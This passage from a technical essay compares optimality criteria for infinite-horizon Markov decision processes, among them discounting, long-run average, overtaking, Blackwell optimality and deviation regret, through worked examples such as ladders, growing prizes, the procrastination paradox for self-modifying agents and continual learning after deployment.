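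A polynomial like this can't have a positive root below 1/(2H). After we divide out any power of ρ, the constant term is a nonzero integer, so its absolute value is at least 1. If ρ is below 1/(2H), the sum of the other terms has absolute value at most H(ρ + ρ² + …), which is less than 1, so they can't cancel the constant term. Since 2H is 4WM^(n−1)C, this gives the bound.

### Thresholds extremely close to one

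Random transitions make the bound much weaker. With 20 states and probabilities in whole percentages, M^(n−1) is 100¹⁹, or 10³⁸. Allamigeon and colleagues also construct MDPs whose thresholds are that extreme, so the weak bound isn't just a flaw in the proof.

In one example, an agent at the start can either wait for a reward of 0 or gamble for a reward of 1. After a gamble, it moves one state along a chain with probability 1/10 and otherwise stays at the start. Each later state works the same way, with a 1/10 chance of moving forward and otherwise a return to the start, until the last state, which traps the agent with a reward of −1 per step forever. With 11 states, the agent must move forward ten times in a row to reach the trap, so a single gamble leads there without a return to the start with probability 10⁻¹⁰. The discounted loss from the trap is about 1/(1 − γ). Multiplied by that probability,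 it outweighs the reward of 1 only when 1 − γ is below about 10⁻¹⁰, but this is enough to make never gambling the Blackwell optimal policy.

This is sensible for an agent that will run forever, because a policy of always gambling is certain to end in the trap. But if the agent will run for a million steps, gambling whenever it can would earn it about 900,000, with roughly a 1 in 11,000 chance of falling in. The Blackwell optimal policy would earn nothing. Like the long-run average, Blackwell optimality has no time scale, so it can require an agent to give up large rewards to avoid a danger it will almost certainly never meet. For a designer, this is a stronger objection than the difficulty of computing the threshold.

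Extreme thresholds also occur in less artificial problems. Mukherjee and Kalyanakrishnan study a simplified medical model in which a patient passes through worsening states of health, the last of which is death. Low, medium and high doses of a drug earn rewards of 10, 8 and 6, and higher doses make recovery more likely. With more than 25 states, the threshold is above 1 − 10⁻¹⁷.

Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds that number to exactly 1. Even before that point, standard methods become slow or inaccurate. On an MDP with only two states, value iteration took 0.1 seconds at γ = 1 − 10⁻³ and about half an hour at 1 − 10⁻⁷. Linear programming gave wrong answers from 1 − 10⁻⁸, and policy iteration, which repeatedly evaluates a policy and improves its actions, had failed by 1 − 10⁻¹⁷.

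### Computing the policy without a discount factor

Mukherjee and Kalyanakrishnan avoid these problems by never giving γ a value. Their algorithms store each policy's value as a ratio of polynomials and ask which of two ratios is larger just below γ = 1. In the A/B problem, writing x for 1 − γ turns B's lead into

e − (5 + e)x

For small x, the first nonzero coefficient determines the sign of the lead. If e is positive, B is better. If e is zero, the lead is −5x, so A is better. The algorithm gets the right answer on both sides of the jump without using the threshold.

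Hordijk et al. (1985), in *Sensitivity-Analysis in Discounted Markovian Decision Problems*, used ratios of polynomials in linear programming. Mukherjee and Kalyanakrishnan later built them into policy iteration and related methods, which gives better guarantees on running time. For deterministic MDPs, the number of operations is at most a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, however many digits the rewards have. For MDPs in general, the expected number grows like e^√(n ln n), up to constants in the exponent, which is faster than any polynomial but slower than exponential growth. The method requires an exact model with every state listed, so it doesn't carry over directly to an agent that learns with a neural network.

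### Uncertain probabilities

A designer often has only estimates of the transition probabilities. A robust MDP replaces each exact probability with a set of plausible ones and scores a policy by its worst case over that set. *Beyond discounted returns* (Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille, 2023) shows that Blackwell's theorem can fail for robust MDPs, even with finitely many states and actions.

The proof fails because the worst case may come from infinitely many possible probabilities and can change with γ. A policy's worst-case value is then no longer a single ratio of polynomials near γ = 1. The difference between two policies' worst-case values might behave like x sin(1/x), with x = 1 − γ, which changes sign infinitely often as x approaches zero, so neither policy would stay ahead.

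How much of the Blackwell guarantee still holds depends on the form of the uncertainty. If the worst case can be chosen separately for each action in each state, Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that some stationary policy comes within any chosen margin of the best normalised score for all γ close enough to 1. But these are exactly the policies with the best worst-case average, so the guarantee no longer covers the finite gains that distinguish Blackwell optimality from average optimality.

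The full theorem holds again if the sets are "definable", meaning that simple enough functions describe them. This condition rules out endless oscillation and covers nearly all the sets used in practice, including those based on common measures of distance between probability distributions. If the uncertainty links different actions in the same state, however, a Blackwell optimal policy may not exist, even for sets with flat sides and finitely many corners. A policy with the best worst-case average may not exist either, and if one does, it may have to depend on the history.

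### Infinitely many states or actions

Blackwell's theorem also requires finitely many states and actions. The earlier whole-number problem shows how it can fail with infinitely many actions.

The same failure can occur with only two actions per state if there are infinitely many states. Suppose the agent may start in any of the states 1, 2, 3, …, and state k offers the A/B choice with e = 1/k. The threshold for state k is 5k/(5k + 1), which is 0.833 in state 1, 0.980 in state 10 and 0.9998 in state 1,000. Only the policy of always choosing B could be Blackwell optimal, because B is better in each state once γ is close enough to 1. But for any fixed γ below 1, A is still better in all states with a large enough k, so no single threshold works for every starting state and no policy is Blackwell optimal.

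We could relax the definition by letting the threshold depend on the starting state, which would make B the best choice everywhere in this example. In *Sensitive optimality criteria in countable state dynamic programming*, Hordijk and Sladky derive the value expansion for MDPs whose states can be numbered 1, 2, 3, … without end, but only under an extra condition of the kind used to keep a process from drifting through ever more distant states.

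## Does the criterion reward endless postponement?

An agent with infinitely many states ahead of it may keep putting off a reward and never collect it. The simplest case is Hutter's waiting agent, described earlier, which can collect a prize only once. The prize is worth (k − 1)/k at step k, so it rises from 0 at step 1 towards 1 as the agent waits.

If the agent knows it will last exactly m steps, it should collect at step m. With m = 1,000, it earns 0.999. As m grows, the best step at which to collect grows without bound. The limit of these best plans is never to collect, which Hutter summarizes as "immortal agents are lazy", and an agent that follows it earns nothing.

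### One prize under four criteria

A discounting agent does collect. Before normalising, collecting at step k is worth γᵏ⁻¹ × (k − 1)/k. Waiting from step k to step k + 1 pays if

γ × k/(k + 1) > (k − 1)/k, which is the same as k² < 1/(1 − γ)

| γ | 1/(1 − γ) | Collects at step | Prize | Discounted total | Effective horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 4 | 0.750 | 0.547 | 7 steps |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 32 | 0.969 | 0.939 | 693 steps |
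| 0.99999 | 100,000 | 317 | 0.997 | 0.994 | 69,314 steps |

For γ near 1, the agent collects at about step 1/√(1 − γ), well within the effective horizon. The agent also collects under Hutter's quadratic weights, which aren't geometric. Collecting is then worth 1/12 at step 2 and 1/18 at step 3, so the agent collects at step 2.

The long-run average gives every plan a score of zero, including never collecting, so it neither rewards nor penalises delay.

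The overtaking criterion ranks each later collection date above the one before it. A plan that collects at step k + 1 is behind a plan that collects at step k when step k arrives, but from the next step on it leads by 1/(k(k + 1)). No plan is therefore best, and the two worst, which tie, are never collecting and collecting the worthless prize at step 1. Choosing the date at random doesn't produce a best plan either, because moving every possible date one step later raises the expected prize.

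Two of Jonsson's axioms are enough to produce this result. Under the first, swapping two rewards never changes the value of a stream, so collecting at step k is as good as collecting the same prize at step k + 1. Under the second, raising a reward makes a stream strictly better, so collecting the larger prize of k/(k + 1) at step k + 1 is better than collecting at step k. Any criterion that satisfies both axioms therefore has no best plan here.

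Blackwell optimality takes dates into account, but it also fails, because no plan stays best as γ approaches 1. Collecting at step k + 1 beats collecting at step k for every γ above 1 − 1/k². Blackwell's theorem doesn't apply because the prize depends on the date, which makes the number of states infinite.

Only discounting picks a date for collecting, and the date depends on γ. If γ is the agent's real chance of surviving each step, that date is the right one. Otherwise, a designer could decide how much loss to accept. For example, collecting at step 100 comes within 0.01 of the upper limit of 1. A reply in the online discussion *utility functions without a maximum* similarly suggests removing the end of the range of choices that causes the problem. Another reply appeals to the limits of real machines. An agent with n bits of memory, and no way to add more, can count at most about 2ⁿ steps,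 so there is a last date on which it could plan to collect.

### Work now, holiday later

In his earlier work, Hutter gives a version with an ongoing reward. An agent that works s days in a row without reward can then take s² days of holiday at a reward of 1 per day. With a lifetime of 110 days, it does best to work for 10 days and take the remaining 100 off, earning 100. Alternating 2 days of work with 4 of holiday would earn only about 73. The initial stretch of work grows with the lifetime, and in the limit the agent works forever and earns nothing.

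Even a long finite lifetime causes trouble if it is only a guess. An agent that expects to last a trillion days works for about a million days before its first holiday, so it earns no reward if someone switches it off after half a million.

The average works better here than with the single prize. Working forever scores 0, while repeating 10 days of work and 100 of holiday scores 10/11. Longer cycles score higher, so no fixed cycle is best. Under discounting with γ = 0.9, the best fixed cycle is 3 days of work and 9 of holiday, with a normalised score of 0.622.

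Hutter suspected that an infinite lifetime would do no harm in problems where actions don't have such distant effects, but he didn't prove it.

### A box that doubles

Discounting no longer rules out endless postponement if rewards can grow without bound. Suppose a box holds a reward of 1 at step 1, and the reward doubles at every step until the agent opens the box. Opening it at step k gives a discounted total of (2γ)ᵏ⁻¹. If γ is above 1/2, waiting another step is always better, so no plan is best. If the reward stops growing at 1,024, which it reaches at step 11, an agent with γ = 0.9 opens the box then.

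*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) adds a fixed cost per step for maintaining such a store. If the cost is 0.1, an agent with γ = 0.9 that always waits gets a discounted total of −1. Under the average criterion, waiting forever scores −0.1 per step and opening the box on any date scores 0. The average criterion therefore rules out waiting forever but ranks all opening dates equally.

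Even a risk of losing everything may not make the agent stop waiting. Suppose each step of waiting triples the reward with probability 1/2 and otherwise destroys it. Waiting ten times gives an expected reward of about 58 times the original, but only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting anything. Each further wait raises the expected reward by half, yet an agent that always waits is certain to end up with nothing.

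### Why never is worse than very late

In all these problems, plans that collect the prize later and later approach the plan of never collecting it as a limit. For the first 999 steps, a plan that collects at step 1,000 is identical to one that never collects, and the later the collection date, the longer the two plans match. The values of the plans that do collect rise towards 1, but the value of never collecting is 0.

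A utility function assigns a value to each complete history of what happens. It is upper semicontinuous if its value can't drop at the limit: whenever the histories in a sequence match some history h for longer and longer, the value of h must be at least the limit superior of their values.

If the agent has finitely many actions at each step and nothing is random, upper semicontinuity guarantees a best plan. Some sequence of plans has values that approach the supremum over all plans. Infinitely many of these plans share a first action, infinitely many of those share a second action, and so on. The shared actions form a plan, and for any number of steps, infinitely many plans in the sequence agree with it that far. By upper semicontinuity, its value is at least the supremum, so it is a best plan.

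*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) proves a similar result for problems that involve chance. The proof assumes continuity, which rules out jumps in both directions. The result covers AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight. The paper includes the growing prize as a warning that without continuity there may be no optimal policy.

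A discounted score is continuous whenever the reward at each step is bounded, because what happens after step n can then change the score by at most a fixed multiple of γⁿ. This limit does not apply to the doubling box, because its rewards grow without bound as the steps go on.

### A button worth pressing once

Suppose an agent gets a total of 1 if it ever presses a button, no matter when, and 0 otherwise. Best plans now exist, since pressing at any date achieves the maximum. But the agent can also wait forever and get 0 without any single step looking like a mistake, because the best total it can still get is 1 both before and after each wait.

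If rewards are bounded and discounted, an agent that always preserves its best attainable value cannot lose that value through endless postponement. The value it could expect at the start equals the discounted rewards from the first n steps plus γⁿ times the value still to come. The second term shrinks to zero as n grows, so the agent must eventually collect the whole value. Without discounting, that term need not shrink, and all of the button's value can remain uncollected forever.

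The table compares this with three other problems. In the job problem, the agent can start a job at any step and then receives a reward of 1 per step forever.

| Criterion | Growing prize | Button | Job | Doubling box, no upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.9 | collect at step 4 | press now | start now | later is always better |
| Long-run average | all plans tie, even never | all plans tie, even never | all dates tie, never is worse | all plans tie, even never |
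| Overtaking | later is always better | all dates tie, never is worse | start now | later is always better |
| Blackwell | later is always better | press now | start now | later is always better |

The average criterion treats the job as overtaking treats the button. It does not penalize any finite delay, but an agent that postpones forever loses the whole reward. Blackwell optimality handles both cases well because it prefers earlier rewards when the plans are otherwise equal.

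The online essay *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* proposes that every reasonable utility function must be upper semicontinuous, which would exclude the button. This requirement would still allow the opposite goal, a button worth 1 if the agent never presses it. Histories with later and later presses are all worth 0, but their limit, where the agent never presses the button, is worth 1, so the value jumps up at the limit instead of down.

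Excluding the first button is a real restriction, because wanting something to happen eventually is an ordinary preference. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* notes that requiring a utility function to be computable also excludes this preference, because a program that has seen no press so far can't tell whether one will come later. The essay presents this as an objection to the requirement, since the preference seems easy to understand.

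Another reply is to keep the preference but change what the agent assumes about waiting. *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming* discusses a procrastinator who puts off washing the dishes. Washing them now becomes essential if the procrastinator assumes that the alternative is never washing them. This works for the button, because the agent faces the same situation at every step, so a fixed rule that waits once waits forever. It works less well for the growing prize, because an agent that makes this assumption collects 1/2 at step 2 when it could have had 0.9 at step 10.

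### Leaving it to a successor

The button is also central to the procrastination paradox, a puzzle about self-trust that Eliezer Yudkowsky described in a 2013 technical report. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) presents it for an agent that can rewrite its own program. The agent departs from its default action only if it finds a formal proof that another action is at least as good. Suppose the default is to press the button. If the agent waits, an identical successor faces the same choice at the next step.

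The agent can then argue for waiting:

1. The successor will either press the button or wait.
2. If it waits, it must have proved that someone will still press the button later.
3. The successor uses the same proof system as the agent, so what it proves is true.
4. Someone will therefore press the button in either case, and it is fine to wait.

Every successor accepts the same argument, so no one ever presses the button.

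The third step is faulty. By Löb's theorem, if a proof system of this kind can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can already prove S. A system that could prove this for every S could prove anything, including 0 = 1. Here, the agent can prove from trust alone that someone will press the button, without anyone having to press it.

If standard set theory (ZFC) is consistent, it can't prove that all its own theorems are true. An agent that uses it can't complete the third step, so it falls back on its default and presses the button. But the same limit prevents the agent from approving harmless changes to its own program if the new version relies on the same proof system. This is the Löbian obstacle, which Fallenstein and Soares describe as how the paradox is solved in ZFC.

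With this utility function, waiting loses nothing as long as someone eventually presses the button, and the proof system leads the agent to believe, falsely, that someone will. An agent that uses ZFC as its proof system presses the button even though its utility function isn't upper semicontinuous. With discounting but unlimited self-trust, the agent's proof system is inconsistent, so the agent can "prove" that waiting is at least as good as pressing even though waiting lowers its utility.

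*Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* claims that upper semicontinuity resolves the paradox in Yudkowsky's formal setting, but leaves out the proof. Even if this is true, the claim can't extend to an agent with unlimited trust in its own system. Replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't avoid the difficulty either. Fallenstein and Soares report that a probabilistic system by Paul Christiano and others has almost the same paradox.

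### Trusting the next version safely

One repair is to give each successor a slightly weaker proof system. The agent starts with T₇, which lets it trust proofs in T₆. Its successor uses T₆ and can trust proofs in T₅, and so on down to T₀, which is ZFC. The agent can hand over the button at most seven times before a successor has to press it. But it can also justify only seven changes to its program this way, which Fallenstein and Soares find unsatisfactory.

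An endless sequence of systems, each trusting the next completely, avoids that limit but brings back the paradox. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff built such a sequence, which is consistent but proves some false statements. According to *Vingean Reflection*, an online list of open problems, an agent that uses this sequence puts off its goal forever.

In *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, Fallenstein constructs an endless sequence of systems that prove only true statements by limiting what each system assumes about the next. The nth system adds one axiom to ordinary arithmetic: if n doesn't encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then the next system is consistent. For any particular n, a mechanical check settles whether n encodes such a proof, so each system can prove that the next one is consistent.

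Consistency is enough to trust claims that something checkable holds at every time t, such as "the world is not destroyed before time t". If such a claim were false, it would fail at some specific time. The next system could check that failure, so it could not also prove the claim without contradicting itself. But no finite wait can show that "someone will eventually press the button" is false, so the agent has no general reason to trust its successor's proof of it.

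Discounting penalizes delay, and it also lets an agent trust its successors' proofs about which plans are better. Fallenstein and Soares assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that a program can compute them and the discount weights exactly. After T steps, a plan can gain at most the total weight of the remaining steps, so a plan that is further behind another than that can never catch up. "This plan is at least as good as the default" is then a claim about every T, and a finite calculation can refute it if it is false, which is why the agent can trust a successor's proof of it.

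*Vingean Reflection* lists some remaining problems with these repairs. An agent using a sequence like Fallenstein's can trust its successor but not an exact copy of itself, so it has to modify itself at every step. Most of the designs also can't rely on results that the agent proved and wrote down earlier. Logicians are still working out when such sequences can exist. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (2025) considers stronger forms of consistency and finds that the answer depends on how complex the definition of the sequence may be, and even on how it is encoded in arithmetic.

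## Does the criterion recognise a best policy that never settles?

Postponing forever is a mistake if the agent ends up with nothing. But in some problems the agent should never stop changing what it does, because any fixed rule it settles on leaves some reward uncollected. The whole-number problem was one example, though it needed infinitely many actions. A ladder needs only two per state.

### Climbing a ladder

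The agent starts on level 1. On level i, it can stay for a reward of 1 − 1/i or climb to level i + 1 for a reward of 0. Ross describes the problem in terms of costs in the 1967 report *Non-Discounted Denumerable Markovian Decision Models*. Xia, Guo and Cao (2020) give the reward version from Martin Puterman's textbook in *On the existence of optimal stationary policies for average Markov decision processes*.

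A stationary policy that doesn't randomise either climbs forever and averages 0, or stops for good on some level k and averages 1 − 1/k. As in the whole-number problem, no such policy averages 1.

An agent can achieve a long-run average reward of 1 by staying i steps on level i before climbing. Its rewards are 0, 0, 1/2, 1/2, 0, 2/3, 2/3, 2/3, 0, and so on. When it leaves level n, it has taken n(n + 3)/2 steps and earned a total reward of n(n − 1)/2, so its running average is (n − 1)/(n + 3). This average is 0.69 after level 10 and 0.96 after level 100, and it tends to 1.

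Xia and colleagues attribute the failure of the stationary policies to a jump in the average reward. As k grows, the policy of stopping on level k approaches always climbing and its average rises towards 1, but always climbing averages 0. The average drops in the same way in the growing-prize example, when the prize is never collected. They prove that some stationary policy is best if each state has finitely many actions and the average has no such jumps. For example, if staying on level k gives a reward of −1/k and climbing gives 0, always climbing is best.

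Ross also found that the agent can randomise instead of counting. If it climbs from level i with probability 1/i and otherwise stays, it spends i steps there on average, and its long-run average is again 1. The agent never stops climbing, but the policy is stationary because it depends only on the current level, which roughly indicates how much time has passed.

Cyrus Derman had asked whether an agent ever needs more than a stationary policy, randomised or not. Fisher and Ross showed that it sometimes does in *An Example in Denumerable Decision Processes* (1968). In the example in Ross's report, the agent scores −1 at every step it spends in a home state and 0 elsewhere. From home it reaches level 1 with probability 1/2 and otherwise stays home. On level i it can try to climb, which works with probability 1/2 and otherwise sends it home. It can also settle there, after which the chance of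 being sent home is 1/2ⁱ per step.

An agent that always settles on level i returns home every 3 − 2/2ⁱ steps on average. Its average cost is 0.4 for i = 2 and 0.3336 for i = 10, and stays above 1/3 for every i. Randomising doesn't help, because a mixture of return times below 3 is still below 3. But the agent can reach 1/3 by settling on level 1 for a long time, then on level 2 for longer, and so on. To do this it must keep track of the date, because the home state looks the same on every return.

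### The other criteria on the ladder

A discounting agent stops climbing on level 4 if γ = 0.9 and on level 32 if γ = 0.999, because climbing one more level raises its discounted return under the same condition as waiting one more step did in the growing-prize problem. Climbing from level i gives up 1 − 1/i once and adds 1/(i(i + 1)) to every later reward, so it takes i² − 1 steps to make up the loss. From level 32 that is 1,023 steps, slightly more than the mean lifespan of 1,000 steps that γ = 0.999 represents.

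Stopping on level 32 still averages 0.969, so the loss is small. The loss is much larger in another of Ross's examples. An agent pays 1 per step until it chooses to stop. If it stops after n steps, it pays nothing for the next n steps and then 2 per step forever. Never stopping has an average cost of 1, and stopping at any date has an average cost of 2. But stopping has a lower discounted cost than never stopping whenever γⁿ is below 1/2, which happens once the free period is long enough relative to the effective horizon. With γ = 0.99, the agent does best to stop after 138 steps. A higher γ makes the agent stop later, but it still stops for every γ below 1.

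No policy on the ladder is optimal under the overtaking criterion. Suppose a policy stays on level i for one step and then climbs. If the agent swaps these steps, climbing first and then staying for one step on level i + 1, it reaches the same level at the same time with 1/i − 1/(i + 1) more reward, and it keeps this lead forever. The swap improves every policy that stays on some level and later climbs. The only other policies are to stop for good on some level, which is worse than stopping one level higher, and to climb forever, which earns nothing.

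No policy is Blackwell optimal either, because as γ approaches 1, a discounting agent stops on ever higher levels, without bound. With infinitely many states, even a Blackwell optimal policy may not have the best average. Flynn (1974), in *Averaging vs. Discounting in Dynamic Programming*, gives an example with bounded rewards.

Discounting therefore has a best policy on the ladder, but one that stops climbing, while overtaking and Blackwell optimality have none. Only the average has a best policy that never stops climbing, and it has far too many of them. Any policy that stays longer and longer on successive levels, without limit, averages 1 in the end, however slowly it climbs:

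| Steps spent staying on level i | Average after 1,000 steps | Average after 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| i | 0.914 | 0.997 |
| i² | 0.884 | 0.989 |
| 2ⁱ | 0.860 | 0.944 |

After a million steps, the fastest of the three climbers in the table has earned about 53,000 more than the slowest, but the average criterion ranks them equally. An agent that knew it would last exactly a million steps would do better than all three by climbing straight to level 1,000 and staying there. It would earn about 998,000, compared with about 997,200 for the fastest climber.

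### Problems that change with time

On the ladder, the rewards and options on each level stay the same. In many planning problems they change with the date, as when a firm replaces machines while technology improves. Schochetman and Smith study such problems when chance plays no part, using a criterion they call efficiency. A plan is efficient if no other plan reaches any state on its path by the same date at a lower total cost. Efficient plans exist under mild conditions, such as finitely many states at each date. Every overtaking optimal plan is efficient, and it also has the best average if any plan's average cost is finite.

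An efficient plan may not have the best average, however, because it can take the most rewarding route to a bad state. On the ladder, the most rewarding way to be on level 5 at step 100 is to climb there at once and stay. The efficient plans are therefore those that climb straight to some level and stay there, or climb forever. None of them achieves the best average, which is 1.

Schochetman and Smith prove that efficient plans have the best average if, by any late enough date N, an agent following a rival plan can switch to the efficient plan's path at a cost that is a negligible fraction of N. This condition holds if costs per step are bounded and switching takes a bounded number of steps. Their theorem on overtaking needed costs that shrink to zero.

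The proof compares the efficient plan with following the rival and then switching, as the overtaking proof did. Here the loss from switching doesn't need to shrink, because dividing it by N makes it negligible. The ladder fails the condition because an agent on level 3 can't quickly join a path that has already reached level 1,000.

The average criterion can also lack a best plan. In one example, a ladder stated in terms of costs, an agent that stays on a level once must stay there forever. Plans can get arbitrarily close to the ideal average, but none attains it. The ordinary ladder has an optimal plan under the average criterion only because the agent can stay for a while and then climb again.

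Efficiency can also break ties between plans with the same average cost. Schochetman and Smith give an example that we can think of as a choice between two suppliers. Each supplier charges nothing one day and almost 2 the next, and one is free on the days when the other charges. On a day when the agent changes supplier, it pays 1 instead. The high price rises gradually towards 2. Every plan has an average cost of 1, and none is overtaking optimal. The only efficient plan is never to change supplier, because two consecutive days with the same supplier always cost slightly less than 2.

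*Average Optimality in Nonhomogeneous Infinite Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2011) notes that when chance is also involved, the best policies are generally non-stationary, and that a policy can start with poor decisions and still be average optimal.

### Risk aversion that fades

A discounting agent's best policy can depend on the date even in a finite MDP if the agent cares about risk. Let S be its discounted total cost. Instead of minimising the expected value of S, a risk-sensitive agent minimises

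(1/λ) × ln E[exp(λS)]

where E is the expected value. When λ is close to 0 this is almost the ordinary expected cost, and a large positive λ puts most of the weight on the worst outcomes.

The total S equals the first cost plus γ times the discounted total from the next step on. The exponent therefore multiplies that later total by λγ, so from the second step the agent acts as if its risk parameter were λγ. After n steps the parameter is λγⁿ, so the agent's aversion to risk fades over time even though the MDP does not change.

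*Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* illustrates this with a small MDP. In a simplified version, the agent faces the same choice every two steps. It can accept a 1/2 chance of a cost of 8 on the next step, or incur a cost of 1 to cut that chance to 1/10. The expected costs are 4 and 1.8, so an agent with λ near 0 chooses the protection. An agent with a large λ doesn't, because it gives most weight to the worst case, which is 8 without protection and 9 with it.

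For γ near 1, the best choice changes when the current risk parameter falls below about 1.61. An agent that starts with λ = 3 and γ = 0.99 goes without protection for 62 steps, then buys it every time. With γ = 0.999, it switches after about 620 steps.

For any fixed γ, the agent eventually settles on a stationary rule, but that rule suits an agent that is nearly indifferent to risk. Blackwell's theorem doesn't carry over directly, because the discounted optimum may not be stationary. The paper describes a weaker result for MDPs where every state can lead to every other in one step. For any step n, if γ is close enough to 1, using the discounting agent's step-n rule forever is best for the risk-sensitive long-run average. How close γ must be depends on n.

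In the example with λ = 3, that rule is to go without protection. A discounting agent eventually abandons it, however close γ is to 1. A designer who wants an agent to keep the same attitude to risk should therefore use the risk-sensitive average, which keeps λ constant, rather than a discounted score with a very high γ.

### Agents that never stop learning

So far the agent has known the problem in advance, but in continual reinforcement learning it has to keep finding out what works. Abel and Precup define this using a basis, which is a set of simple behaviours, such as one for each possible setting of a neural network's weights. After each experience, the agent uses a learning rule to pick a behaviour from the basis to follow. The agent stops learning if, from some point on, it acts like one fixed member of the basis. A problem is continual if none of the best agents ever stops learning.

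The definition doesn't specify which score makes an agent "best". It could be the average or the discounted sum, and the choice can determine whether a problem is continual. In the ladder problem, suppose the basis is the set of stationary policies that don't randomise. Under the average, every best agent keeps climbing, so the problem is continual. Under discounting with γ = 0.999, climbing to level 32 and staying there is best, so the problem isn't continual. If we add randomised stationary policies to the basis, the problem stops being continual under the average too, because the basis now contains a best policy, which climbs from level i with probability 1/i.

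Abel and Precup prove that a change of basis can have this effect in general. They reply that the basis is rarely arbitrary in practice, because limits on memory and computing power determine which networks a designer can use. It is still odd that the agent on the ladder counts as a continual learner, since it knows everything about the ladder and is only following a timetable. This happens because the definition describes behaviour, and an agent can keep changing its behaviour without learning anything.

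Their experiment uses an environment that contains ten MDPs with different best policies and switches between them at random, with probability 0.001 per step, without telling the agent which one is active. They compared two versions of Q-learning over 250 runs, one that always gave new experience the same weight and one that reduced that weight to zero over time. The constant-weight version earned a higher average reward, as one would expect when what the agent has learned keeps going out of date.

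*Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) builds on the same definitions to bring risk into continual learning, and treats Abel and Precup's performance score as the special case in which the agent is risk-neutral.

### Average reward with limited computing

Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, propose as a score the highest long-run average reward an agent can get with limited computing per step. This limit can make endless learning worthwhile even in a world that follows fixed laws. Suppose electricity prices follow one pattern in summer and another in winter. A large network can learn both patterns and then stop learning, but a small one that can hold only one pattern at a time has to relearn the current pattern every season.

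Under this score, forgetting is harmful only if the agent will need the information again and can't relearn it quickly. Kumar and colleagues contrast this with the common practice of testing agents on old tasks, which can reward them for remembering things they will never use.

They concede that the average has a weakness. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses one of two coins to toss and gets a reward for heads. Every agent that eventually settles on the better coin gets the same average, however long it takes. They reply that speed does matter if someone keeps replacing the coins, because a slow learner then loses reward after every replacement.

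This effect depends on how often the world changes. If it changes with probability 0.001 per step, an agent that needs 50 steps to relearn spends about 5% of its time doing so, and one that needs 200 steps spends about 18%. But if the changes come at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, both shares tend to zero, and the average no longer distinguishes the two agents. So the answer holds only if changes keep coming often enough.

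Even with regular changes, an agent can waste its first 10,000 steps without lowering its average. Kumar and colleagues mention Blackwell optimality as a possible second criterion, but suspect that agents' limited capacity makes a second criterion unnecessary. Adding Blackwell optimality could also leave no best agent, as in the ladder example.

*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey of agents that adapt using their recent history, raises a different objection. Two agents can have similar averages even though one recovers at once after every change and the other fails badly after changes but does very well between them. The survey recommends also measuring recovery time and dynamic regret, which compares the agent with the best policy for the current conditions. Dynamic regret is easiest to use in a simulation, where the researcher knows that policy.

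### Deviation regret

Bowling and Elelimy suggest judging an agent by whether it could have done better in the situations it actually reached. They call a systematic change to the agent's policies a deviation. An example is "always use policy π, whatever the learning rule picks". The deviation regret after T steps is

average over t = 1, …, T of [expected discounted reward from step t with the deviation − the same without it]

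where both rewards run over a fixed number of future steps. An agent is "hindsight rational" for a set of deviations if its regret for each of them tends to zero. The measure combines two of the criteria, since it discounts rewards from each starting point but gives all starting points equal weight.

Unlike averaging discounted values over a policy's own visits, this criterion doesn't reduce to the long-run average. This is because the deviation starts from states the agent reached rather than those the deviation would have reached.

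We can apply the same formula to the ladder, although Bowling and Elelimy assume finitely many states. Let γ = 0.9 and let the deviations be the deterministic stationary policies. An agent that stays on level 2 forever has positive regret, because climbing to level 4 has a higher discounted score. An agent that stays on level 4 has no regret, because climbing further isn't worth the delay. An agent that stays i steps on each level i has regret that tends to zero, because it climbs more and more rarely. The last two agents both pass the test, although the one that stays on level 4 averages 0.75 and the one that keeps climbing averages 1.

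Bowling and Elelimy accept that deviation regret doesn't rank agents, because different agents reach different situations and it is unclear what comparing their regrets would mean. They recommend it for judging whether an agent is adapting well, without assuming that the environment follows fixed laws or lets the agent return to earlier states. The idea comes from game theory, where opponents may respond to an agent's past actions. An agent can estimate its regret from its own experience if it randomises enough to try the actions the deviation would have taken.

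However, an agent can avoid regret by ruining its prospects. If it breaks its only motor, no deviation can do better from then on, and its regret per step tends to zero. The average criterion does count this loss if another agent could have kept the motor running forever.

### Learning after deployment

*Position* recommends deviation regret for systems that keep learning while in use. It objects that average reward makes sense as a measure only if agents can recover from their mistakes, whereas real systems can fail or shut down for good. This objection is strongest when failure is certain. If every robot eventually breaks down and earns nothing afterwards, they all have an average reward of zero, whether they worked for a day or ten years. But deviation regret doesn't measure how long a robot lasted either. The total reward up to the breakdown is a better score for that.

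The paper's main argument is that an agent should keep learning whenever it still gets a reliable reward signal and its world is too complex for it to master. The world may change because of the agent's actions or for outside reasons, its designers may change its goals, and the agent may meet situations absent from its training. An agent that has already found a perfect policy, such as a program that has solved checkers, has no need to keep learning.

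One of its examples is Cursor Tab, a code-completion system that handles over 400 million requests a day. Its developers can release a new version and collect data for the next in 1.5 to 2 hours. The system made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted 28% more of those it made. Another example is the system that the ride-hailing company Lyft uses to match drivers with riders. It learns from live results and brought in over $30 million a year in extra revenue.

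These cases support learning after deployment, but they don't favour any of the criteria for endless streams. Cursor Tab's training maximises the reward from a single suggestion, which amounts to setting γ to 0. Lyft tested its system by alternating between policies and comparing the results, so it measured performance over limited periods.

Some engineers may prefer a fixed policy because they can test it thoroughly before release. *Position* argues that a fixed policy can still become unsafe as the world changes, and recommends continuous monitoring with a fallback policy ready. This argument is reasonable where the world changes and mistakes are reversible, but weaker where a single bad update could do permanent harm.

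The measures answer different questions:

| Measure | What it tells a designer | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | How much the agent earns per step in the long run | Any finite period of losses |
| Dynamic regret | How far the agent falls short of the best policy for current conditions | Whether the agent brought about bad conditions itself |
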